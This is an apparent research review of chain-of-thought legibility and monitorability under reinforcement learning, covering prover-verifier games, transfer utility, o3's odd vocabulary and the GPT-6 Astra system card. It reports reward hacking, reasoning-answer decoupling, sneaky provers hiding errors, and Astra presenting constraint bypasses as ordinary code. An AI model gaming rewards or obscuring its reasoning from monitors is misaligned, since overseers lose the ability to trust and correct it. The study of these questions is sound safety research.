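The simplest remedy was to show the model some good reasoning before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks where CIR and SR were near zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. The table gives approximate results after reinforcement learning.

| Explanations shown | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
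| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose too, from about 30% without explanations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The model learned from the explanations how to solve the tasks as well as how to write, so clearer reasoning may not have caused the gain.

The other remedy adds the CIR or SR score to the outcome reward and needs no examples. Rewarding either score generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. On tasks the model could hardly do, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy, because it provided no information about how to solve them.

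Each score then becomes a proxy objective with its own weaknesses. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also tested a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. For CIR, the researchers do not remove the answer from the chain, so a chain that reveals the answer only in its last line can score highly even if everything before that is meaningless. In one example from a model trained with the CIR reward, the chain contains two long lists of unexplained numbers followed by "The answer is: 557".

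### Useful reasoning can still be wrong

Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. Yu and colleagues also trained on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. They present the trained model's solution to one problem, finding the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|, as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning.

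The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. This reasoning may well have determined the answer, and a reader could follow it to the same number, but it is unsound because it uses the wrong shape.

The MATH result also shows how much the findings depend on the task. Many ReasoningGym exercises are short manipulations that a network may be able to learn without writing out the steps, and the researchers chose tasks on which the 3-billion-parameter model started with intermediate accuracy. The results also varied with model size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on both measures on most tasks, while a 7-billion-parameter model more often ended with higher sufficiency, though its CIR was still close to zero on some tasks. All of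 these models began without training in long reasoning, and their chains were limited to 1,024 tokens. The rates therefore shouldn't be applied to frontier models, whose monitorability needs separate tests.

### Reasoning to one answer and choosing another

Training on a reward can also lead a model to give answers that don't depend on its written reasoning, even when that reasoning is correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them with GRPO. In one version of the training data, the right answer was always option A. Only right answers were rewarded, but a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

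On 135 test questions with shuffled options, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time after this training and was right 31% of the time. The same model trained on shuffled options was right 82% of the time. Some models worked out the correct number in their reasoning and then chose A. For Qwen2.5-3B, this happened on 19% of questions according to a program that extracted the last number from the reasoning, but on 66% according to a language-model judge. After training on shuffled options, the figures were 0% and 6%.

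The estimates of 19% and 66% are too far apart for either to be reliable. The training schedule may also have encouraged models to separate their answers from their reasoning, since it first rewarded a letter alone, then an answer followed by reasoning, and only at the end reasoning followed by an answer. A model could learn to choose A before it had to reason. However, the shuffled models followed the same schedule, so the schedule alone can't explain the result. The effect was also small in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 2% by the program's count and 5% by the judge's. The experiment is good evidence that outcome rewards can teach a model to disregard its own correct reasoning, but only when the training data contain an easier way to earn the reward.

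### Larger reasoning models

Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of leading open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions. This extends the concern beyond small models, but a step with no effect can still be useful. A model that checks a correct calculation will usually keep its answer, so removing the check changes nothing on that problem. The same check might catch a mistake on another problem.

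Stronger evidence comes from a laboratory at Arizona State University, which replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the laboratory, thinks the text helps a model retrieve a suitable answer without describing how the model does so. If he is right, the tokens can have a large effect on the answer even when their meaning contributes little, and a test that only shortens the chain can't show whether the effect comes from their meaning.

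Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says this view is wrong about current models, which he says reason as a person would. He points to the chain of thought behind OpenAI's May 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. OpenAI published this chain of thought as a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Readers can check the proof, but they can't use the summary to test whether the original reasoning produced that proof.

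## Does training for correctness make solutions harder to check?

A reader can check whether a solution is right without knowing how the model found it, but only if the solution is legible enough for mistakes to show. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the OpenAI experiment that started research on outcome rewards and legibility.

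### Forty-five seconds per solution

They started from a GPT-4-family model that they had lightly fine-tuned on mathematics, including human-written proofs. They then trained it with PPO on grade-school word problems, combining GSM8K with about 100,000 similar synthetic problems. The reward depended only on the final answer, apart from a small KL divergence penalty.

Accuracy rose to a high level, but solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible while still reaching the right answer. The reward did little to discourage this, because a second attempt can catch a mistake in the first, and extra text carried no penalty until about step 8,000, when solutions reached the maximum length and accuracy dropped sharply.

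To measure legibility, the researchers showed contractors solutions from the starting model and the trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. In the main study, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgements. They had at most 45 seconds per solution and could not use scratch paper or a calculator. Each saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would have given about 50% accuracy.

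The contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the solutions came from the starting model. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their performance declined most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where users most need to check the answer.

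### What the contractors' errors measure

The time limit makes it hard to separate the effects of length and clarity. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read roughly 250 tokens in 45 seconds, so a contractor may not have reached the end of a solution that worked through the problem three times. Contractors were told to make their best guess when time ran out. Length is probably not the whole explanation, since the late solutions were also hard to understand. But the study doesn't show how much accuracy a reader with more time would lose.

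Some of the contractors' recorded errors may also have been reasonable judgements. The instructions asked contractors to assess the whole solution, but the researchers seem to have labelled solutions by the final answer alone. A contractor who rejected a solution because of a faulty step, even though its final answer was right, would then have been marked wrong.

The choice of problems may also have contributed to the decline. Kirchner and colleagues left out problems on which a model's 128 attempts were all right or all wrong. As a model improves, it gets more of the easy problems right every time, so the remaining ones tend to be harder. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the contractors did better on successive versions of another model whose accuracy was also improving.

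That other model came from the remedy the researchers proposed. It is based on the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021.

### The helpful prover and the sneaky prover

The game has two players. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores them. Training alternates between them over several rounds.

1. **Train the verifier.** It sees pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to score right ones above wrong ones. In the first round, the solutions come from the starting model. In later rounds, some come from earlier provers, so the verifier learns from the tricks that fooled its predecessors.
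2. **Train the prover.** A prompt assigns it one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. **Start again.** Both models return to their original parameters, and only the verifier's training data change.

In the most successful version, the prover's reward depends on V, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch:

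reward = V, if V is above zero and the solution suits the role

reward = −V, if V is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role

reward = −1, if V is zero or below

The table applies this to a batch of four solutions.

| Solution | V | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and very convincing | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
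| Right but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and very unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

This method rewards the helpful role less for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a wrong but fairly convincing one, which weakens the pressure towards correctness. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the two roles quickly developed different styles. The researchers think the verifier could then tell correct solutions from wrong ones by style, without learning to find mistakes.

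"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" proves a theorem about an idealised game in which the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. The game is in equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover is always right and convincing, and no wrong solution can fool the verifier. Real language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions, so whether the training works has to be tested by experiment.

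### How much legibility the game kept, and at what cost

The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with three kinds of newly trained sneaky prover. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When the verifier had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until the fifth round.

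The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution correctly reaches 5 × 9 but gives the answer as 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's age, and concludes that the father is 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so someone checking only the calculations would miss the mistake.

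Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds of the game went on. By the end, the prover was substantially more accurate than the starting model, and its solutions were as legible as that model's, but not more so.

OpenAI reports that training with the prover-verifier game achieved half the accuracy gain of training on correctness alone. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60% with the game and 80% with training on correctness alone. Together with OpenAI's figure, these imply a starting accuracy of about 40%.

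Kirchner and colleagues say they may have overstated how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility, because the prover's chain of thought was also its finished solution, so it had no private space for rough work. Stopping the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but more legible, might also have reduced the measured loss, but they knew of no principled way to choose that point.

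### Verifiers that are too small or too large

The game worked similarly with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father contained repeated promises to introduce "useful concepts" and ended with 385 dollars as the answer.

When the verifier was as large as the prover, training produced solutions that were accurate but hard to check, and the verifier didn't become more robust between rounds. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though poor training settings could also explain the result. If their suspicion is right, having a model of similar ability approve a solution won't necessarily make the solution easier for people to check.

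### Rewarding only convincingness

In another variant, the prover had no assigned role, and its reward was just the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues call this iterative Goodharting because it resembles ordinary RLHF.

The researchers continued each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, then added its solutions to the verifier's training data. In the early rounds, the prover learned to score well with the verifier using mostly wrong answers. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with gold reward models, but here the researchers could check every answer.

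Retraining the verifier generally made the prover take longer to reach this point in later rounds, and some verifiers withstood the full 8,000 steps. But retraining made verifiers more resistant to other kinds of attack only in some cases, and contractors' accuracy didn't differ significantly across the three rounds tested. The variant can therefore make a verifier more robust, but there is no good evidence that it makes solutions more legible to people.

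That human result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part. They had a minute for each solution and judged the rounds in order over a month, so they may have improved with practice or become tired. Two other results depend on the same pilot: contractors' declining accuracy on sneaky solutions, and their difficulty with solutions from the game with a full-sized verifier. The paper's abstract presents the result on sneaky solutions as a main finding, although the evidence for it is much weaker than for the result on the helpful prover.

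Even the main study covers only one family of models and one kind of problem. Grade-school problems are short enough that a contractor can sometimes check the model's answer by solving the problem themselves. That isn't possible for a long proof, so illegible text might do more harm there. The experiment is good evidence that outcome rewards can make solutions harder for hurried people to check, but it doesn't establish how often this happens with other models, penalties or length limits. It also doesn't show the active persuasion that Wen and colleagues studied, since the reward didn't encourage misleading anyone.

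### A separate model to write the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model find the answer in whatever way works best and training another to turn its work into a readable solution. Kim and Lee tested this by training a solver, based on Llama 2 7B, on correctness alone and then freezing it. They trained a second copy of Llama 2 7B, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier, Qwen2-1.5B, could check them.

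The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even when that answer is wrong. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, and receives the true answer so that it can avoid giving it. The verifier trains on solutions from both translators. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
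| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 34.7 for the ordinary game. However, this version of the ordinary game was a weak baseline. It achieved only 27% of the solver's accuracy gain, compared with about half in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the loss.

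Whether the tax has gone depends on how legible the translations are, which Kim and Lee did not test with human readers. They found that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over two rounds, which is encouraging, but a short solution can leave out a step the reader needs.

The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and for nearly all of these the translator wrote a solution ending in the same wrong answer. The benefit to users depends on whether the rewriting exposes such errors or hides them, and the training reward did not clearly favour exposing them. When the solver was wrong, a translation with a below-average verifier score received a reward of −2, while one with an above-average score received the negative of that score. Kim and Lee standardised the scores in groups of four, which limits them to about 1.7, so a translation that scored as more convincing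 than average was always penalised less than one that scored below average.

A translation also doesn't reveal how the solver reached its answer, so it can't be used to monitor the solver's reasoning.

### Can a weaker model finish the reasoning?

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how useful reasoning models' chains of thought are to weaker models. The study collected 84,396 chains from 12 open models on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and law-school logic questions (LSAT).

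They cut each correct chain after every third sentence and, for each cut, had a weaker model continue from the text before it and answer the question. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 1B. Transfer utility is their accuracy averaged over the length of the chain. For example, if they were right 20% of the time with cuts in the first half and 80% of the time with cuts in the second, it would be 50%. The sufficiency metric of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also relies on a second model, but it uses the whole chain with the answer removed.

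Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing and the most efficient models rank lowest. The table shows their results on MATH for eight of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 748 | 36% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 55% |
| Magistral Small | 85% | 684 | 34% |
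| Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 610 | 40% |
| OpenReasoning 32B | 81% | 4,471 | 58% |
| QwQ 32B | 40% | 1,311 | 53% |

The conclusion fits GPT-OSS-120B, which is the most accurate model over all three tests but ranks 11th of 12 on transfer utility. It doesn't fit Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which are the most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models and rank first and third on transfer utility. The pattern for efficiency is clearer, as short chains mostly score low on transfer utility and the correlation between the two measures, length and transfer utility, is 0.68.

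Part of Kimi's lead comes from stating the answer early. When the researchers excluded every excerpt that already contained the answer, Kimi fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. GPT-OSS-120B then ranked last on both.

### Why the correlation doesn't show that training caused the loss

The main statistic for accuracy is its correlation of −0.39 with transfer utility. It pools 36 results, one for each model on each test, so it mixes differences between models with differences between tests. The models averaged 83% accuracy on MATH and 50% on GPQA, while transfer utility averaged 45% on MATH and 55% on GPQA. GPQA is multiple choice, so a weaker model can sometimes guess the answer, which probably raises transfer utility on that test. These differences between the tests would produce a negative correlation even if accuracy and transfer utility were unrelated among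 the models.

Recalculating the correlation within each test from the published averages gives −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on LSAT. With only 12 models, none of these is distinguishable from zero. The published confidence interval, from −0.42 to −0.36, is narrow because the researchers resampled chains of thought from the same 12 models, so it doesn't reflect how much the result might change with different models.

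A stronger correlation still wouldn't identify the cause. The 12 models differ in size, pretraining data and post-training, and at least one, a Qwen model, learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Some developers may also have worked harder than others to keep the reasoning short, and GPT-OSS-120B's low score could result from that brevity rather than from training for correctness. The study also limited each response to 8,192 tokens, which may have lowered the accuracy of models that reason at greater length. Roytburg and colleagues warn against reading their correlations as causal.

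In OpenAI's experiment, training for correctness made solutions longer, and people in a hurry found them harder to judge. In the comparison of 12 models, by contrast, longer reasoning was more useful to a weaker model, which has no trouble reading several thousand tokens. A chain of reasoning can therefore be legible to a model but not to a person in a hurry.

### Finishing a solution and finding its mistakes

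Roytburg and colleagues also asked weaker models to judge whether chains of thought were correct, since checking reasoning is a different task from continuing it. On mathematics problems that most of the 12 models had got wrong, Phi-3-Mini caught 81% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong chains and 73% of Kimi's, but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Phi-3-Mini tended to detect errors better in chains from models with higher transfer utility. This suggests that the most accurate model's rare mistakes on mathematics may be among the hardest for a weak monitor to notice.

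However, the result depends heavily on the monitor. OLMo 3 7B, a larger model, caught 14% of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong chains but also only 23% of those from Kimi, the model with the highest transfer utility. It did best on the two Gemma models, catching nearly 80% of their wrong chains. On science questions, transfer utility did not predict detection once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the monitors lacked the necessary knowledge.

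### Training a model to be useful to a weaker one

A training experiment gives better evidence on whether accuracy and transfer conflict. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, using an ordinary outcome reward in one run. In the other, they added a reward when a frozen 3-billion-parameter model could reach the right answer from the 7B model's solution, cut off at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length. This transfer reward had ten times the weight of the reward for the 7B model's own answer.

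| Test | Before training | Outcome reward | Outcome and transfer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| GSM8K | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| AMC23 | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% |

Accuracy was higher with the transfer reward on all four tests, so making solutions useful to a weaker model doesn't have to reduce accuracy. One reason may be that the smaller model usually needs a sound start to reach the right answer, so the transfer reward also encourages correctness. The prover-verifier game is more demanding because its verifier must also reject wrong solutions written to deceive it.

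A model can also exploit Lee and colleagues' transfer reward by stating the answer in the first third of its solution, so that the smaller model only has to repeat it. This would raise the reward without making any step easier to check, and the accuracy figures can't show whether it happened.

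## Does more reinforcement learning make frontier models' reasoning unreadable?

The unintelligible solutions to grade-school problems in OpenAI's experiment were finished answers. Large reasoning models write a private chain of thought before answering, and an outcome reward doesn't depend on its wording either.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) is an early example of a model trained with little besides such a reward after pretraining. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on examples of written reasoning. The model learned to solve hard problems, but DeepSeek's paper describes its chains of thought as hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

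The company first fine-tuned its main model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of readable examples. It also added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain that are in the target language, such as English for an English question. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, consistency gradually declined without this reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left accuracy about the same on mathematics and slightly lowered it on programming.

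Any second reward pulls training partly away from the first, so the small loss doesn't prove that mixing languages helps a model reason. The language reward is a narrow proxy for readability, because a chain of thought made of English words in a meaningless order would receive the full reward.

### Odd words in o3's reasoning

OpenAI's o3, also from 2025, used English strangely, with one chain containing the words "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied o3 with OpenAI and found that such vocabulary was common. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. o3 used the odd words more often when answering science questions than in tests for scheming, so deliberate concealment probably does not explain most of them.

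Some of this vocabulary, such as "marinade" and "illusions", also appears in published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, and they were more frequent when the reasoning was stuck in a loop.

### Monitorability during two training runs

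Odd wording matters less if a monitor can still work out what the model is doing. In December 2025, OpenAI measured this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, using three kinds of test:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change affected the answer.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible solutions, and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
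- **Outcome-property tests** check whether the monitor can predict something about the result, such as whether a program cheats.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper, used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor in its main results. The monitor's score depended on both the cases it caught and those it correctly cleared.

During two of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and in almost every setting, reading them worked much better than reading only the model's actions and final output. Monitorability was still low on some tests, especially one that looked for reasoning about pleasing the user.

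To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about a hundred, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks. At equal capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was usually easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can work out more without writing it down. The smaller model needs more computation at inference to match the larger one, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

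Asking a follow-up question also helped the monitor. After a model had answered, the researchers asked, for example, whether it had used the hint meaningfully, and gave the monitor the new chain of thought. That chain of thought revealed more than the model's reply to the follow-up question did.

These results are good evidence against the idea that large amounts of reinforcement learning inevitably ruin monitorability. But they cover only two runs by one developer, at the scale of late 2025, and OpenAI says that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability. The early rise may also reflect longer chains of thought rather than more transparent ones. The comparison of model sizes is even less certain, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

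### How odd text can still be informative

Readability and monitorability are different measurements. A monitor may need only one clear sentence about the tests to detect cheating, even if the rest of the chain of thought is full of words like "marinade". A fluent chain may still omit the hint that decided the answer.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make this distinction precise. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought and Y the property that the monitor wants to predict, such as whether the output cheats. An ideal monitor that reads the chain as well as the prompt gains δ in accuracy over one that reads only the prompt, where

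0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the chain reduces uncertainty about the property once the prompt is known. If it is 0.02 nats, reading the chain can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, however clear the writing is.

A real monitor can perform worse than an ideal one for two reasons. It may fail to extract what the chain implies about the output, which the paper calls the information gap. It may also evaluate the property incorrectly even when it predicts the output correctly. Odd wording in the chain widens the information gap, and omitting information from the chain lowers the best performance any monitor can achieve.

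OpenAI's stable scores are therefore compatible with o3's strange vocabulary. The choice of monitor may also have helped keep the scores stable. GPT-5's own reasoning contains some of the same words, so it may interpret them better than a person would. In theory, there is no information gap when a model monitors itself.

### Four explanations for strange wording

OpenAI's December study names random drift and length limits as ways that reinforcement learning could make reasoning harder to monitor. Researchers debating the subject online in 2026 added others. The table gives four explanations and what each predicts.

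| Explanation | Mechanism | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected drift | Wording changes because the reward ignores it | Oddness grows during training, differs between runs and brings no benefit, so correcting it costs little |
| Compression | Penalties for length favour shorter text | Stronger penalties make the text terser, and restoring clear wording takes more tokens |
| Leftover text | Training reinforces useless words that happened to be in successful attempts | Deleting the odd words leaves accuracy unchanged |
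| Inherited style | The model keeps the style of the examples it learned from before reinforcement learning | Readable examples lead to readable reasoning, and new models copy the quirks of old ones |

Leftover text is easy to explain with GRPO, which reinforces meaningless phrases along with the useful steps in a successful attempt. Meta reported something similar when it trained its code model, CWM. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later, when some attempts containing it succeeded and training reinforced them. Both sides of the 2026 debate accept that o3's repeated sequences probably do nothing, but they disagree about how much of its other odd vocabulary is equally useless.

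DeepSeek-V3.2's abbreviations often save no tokens, even though its reasoning looks clearly compressed. Its training penalised long chains of thought, and on logic puzzles its sentences lose verbs and spaces as the reasoning goes on. But "Dog" is one token, while the model's "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and would have taken 89 with the words written out.

The occasional Chinese phrases in such chains can also contain spelling mistakes that a person would make on a phonetic keyboard. The models therefore seem to be imitating people's hurried notes rather than inventing an efficient code. A length penalty could still cause this, because notes are usually shorter than full sentences, even if some of the abbreviations don't save any length.

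More than one explanation may be right for o3. Some words in its chains of thought had already taken on new meanings before safety training, which fits drift during reinforcement learning. The extreme repetition was absent at that stage and seems to have come mostly from the safety training, which fine-tuned the chains directly. Supervised training therefore doesn't always make reasoning more readable.

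### Is drift the default?

The main dispute in 2026 was about what happens when a developer rewards only outcomes and does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. One side expects words to change their meaning enough to make the reasoning hard to follow, and cites R1-Zero, o3 and CWM, which come from three different companies. The reasoning could still be in English, like private notes that only their writer understands. This side doesn't predict a completely new language, though critics sometimes assume it does.

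Others regard o3 as an exception. Reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and later DeepSeek models is much closer to ordinary English, even though some of these models are more capable than o3 and several probably had more reinforcement learning. On this view, a model that starts out reasoning readably tends to continue doing so, and o3's vocabulary came from a flawed training process that a developer could improve.

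Anthropic's models seemed to support this second view. The company said that from Claude 4.5 onward it no longer directly rewarded or penalised the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, although it still fine-tuned on reasoning from earlier models. The models' reasoning stayed readable. But Anthropic later found that it had accidentally shown its graders the chain of thought in some training episodes, so direct pressure might also have kept the reasoning readable.

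OpenAI discovered a similar accident in its own training and concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and judged that it removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised.

The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is just as hard to interpret. Frequent users describe its reasoning as usually clear, possibly because of the readable examples and the language reward. But the researcher Arun Jose's illegibility scores, where higher means harder to read, were 4.30 for R1 and 4.59 for R1-Zero. Either DeepSeek's countermeasures did little to improve readability, or the scores leave out much of what readers notice.

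The range of readable models is strong evidence that high capability doesn't require unreadable reasoning. It is weaker evidence that reasoning stays readable by default, because outsiders rarely know whether a developer trained it to be clear. However, defenders of the drift view can't attribute every readable model to undisclosed training for clarity and still treat every unreadable one as confirmation, because then no released model could count against their view.

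### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Six months later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the decline came from shorter chains that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra also wrote empty or nearly empty chains more often. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three environments but remained in two others. On one set of health questions, for example, a patient's opinion in the prompt influenced Astra's answers, but the justification in the chain looked independent of that opinion.

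Wording played a smaller part. In impossible coding tasks, Sol was more explicit about bypassing a constraint, while Astra often presented the same workaround as ordinary code modularisation. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, in some environments because Astra's answers were more open about what had influenced them. Monitors that saw everything generally still did worse with Astra.

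The UK AI Security Institute separately tested legibility and found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear. Astra's raw reasoning was still generally understandable, and the institute expects context would explain some of the unclear phrases. These were single-turn tests, and preliminary evidence suggests that Astra's reasoning may be less legible in later turns of a longer task.

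The institute also found that, without written reasoning, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The time horizon is the length of problem a model solves half the time. Astra's figure may be inflated if it had seen some of the problems in training. Even so, a model that can solve harder problems without writing has less need for a long chain of thought, which fits OpenAI's finding that brevity caused most of the decline in monitorability. As with Gemini 4 Argon, monitorability fell although the reasoning was still legible.

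### Was reinforcement learning the cause?

OpenAI's researchers attribute Astra's decline to a large increase in general ability, not to direct pressure on the chain of thought or to changes in architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that ability explains much of the decline but argues that it was larger than the earlier trend would predict. Another possible cause is recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more computation before it writes each token. OpenAI says that Astra uses only a little of it and that the effect was minimal. The commentary also suggests that pretraining data now contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning.

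In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues separated some of these influences in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They used two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the chain's style or content when told to. Base models that were better at predicting text could do more without a chain, as could models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over the chain.

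The OpenAI team expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to this is less consistent. According to the commentary on Astra, OpenAI's March study found that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their chains of thought. Greater control also doesn't mean that a model will write unclearly without being asked to. The shorter chains, which accounted for most of Astra's loss of monitorability, may result as much from better pretraining as from reinforcement learning.

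### Rewarding informative reasoning

Penalising a model during training when a monitor flags its chain of thought can teach the model to hide a problem without removing it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead tried a reward that involves no monitor and favours chains that help to predict the model's own output.

For each prompt, the model writes several chains, each followed by an output. The reward for a chain is

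reward = (1 ÷ output length) × log(probability of its output after this chain ÷ average probability of that output after all the chains)

Suppose there are four chains and the output is one token long. If the output has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 20% after each of the other three, the average is 35% and the reward is log(0.80/0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 80% after every chain, the reward is zero, because knowing which chain the model wrote doesn't help predict the output.

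Training concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of reasoning chains. A separate constraint limits how much the outputs that follow a given chain can change, which discourages the model from giving its words new private meanings.

To test the method, Anwar and colleagues first deliberately damaged a model's reasoning. They trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a length penalty, which cut its average chain on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 71 sentences to 24. A language model then graded each chain on Emmons and colleagues' legibility and coverage scales, and the monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two grades. The table shows the damage and how much of it the new reward repaired.

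| Test | Score before compression | Score after compression | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

The compression did surprisingly little harm to readability. On GPQA Diamond, the model dropped two-thirds of its sentences but lost only 0.31 points out of 4, so moderate pressure on length doesn't by itself make reasoning unreadable. With little harm to undo, the repair gained only about 0.18 points, though graders from Anthropic and Google found gains of about the same size. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved.

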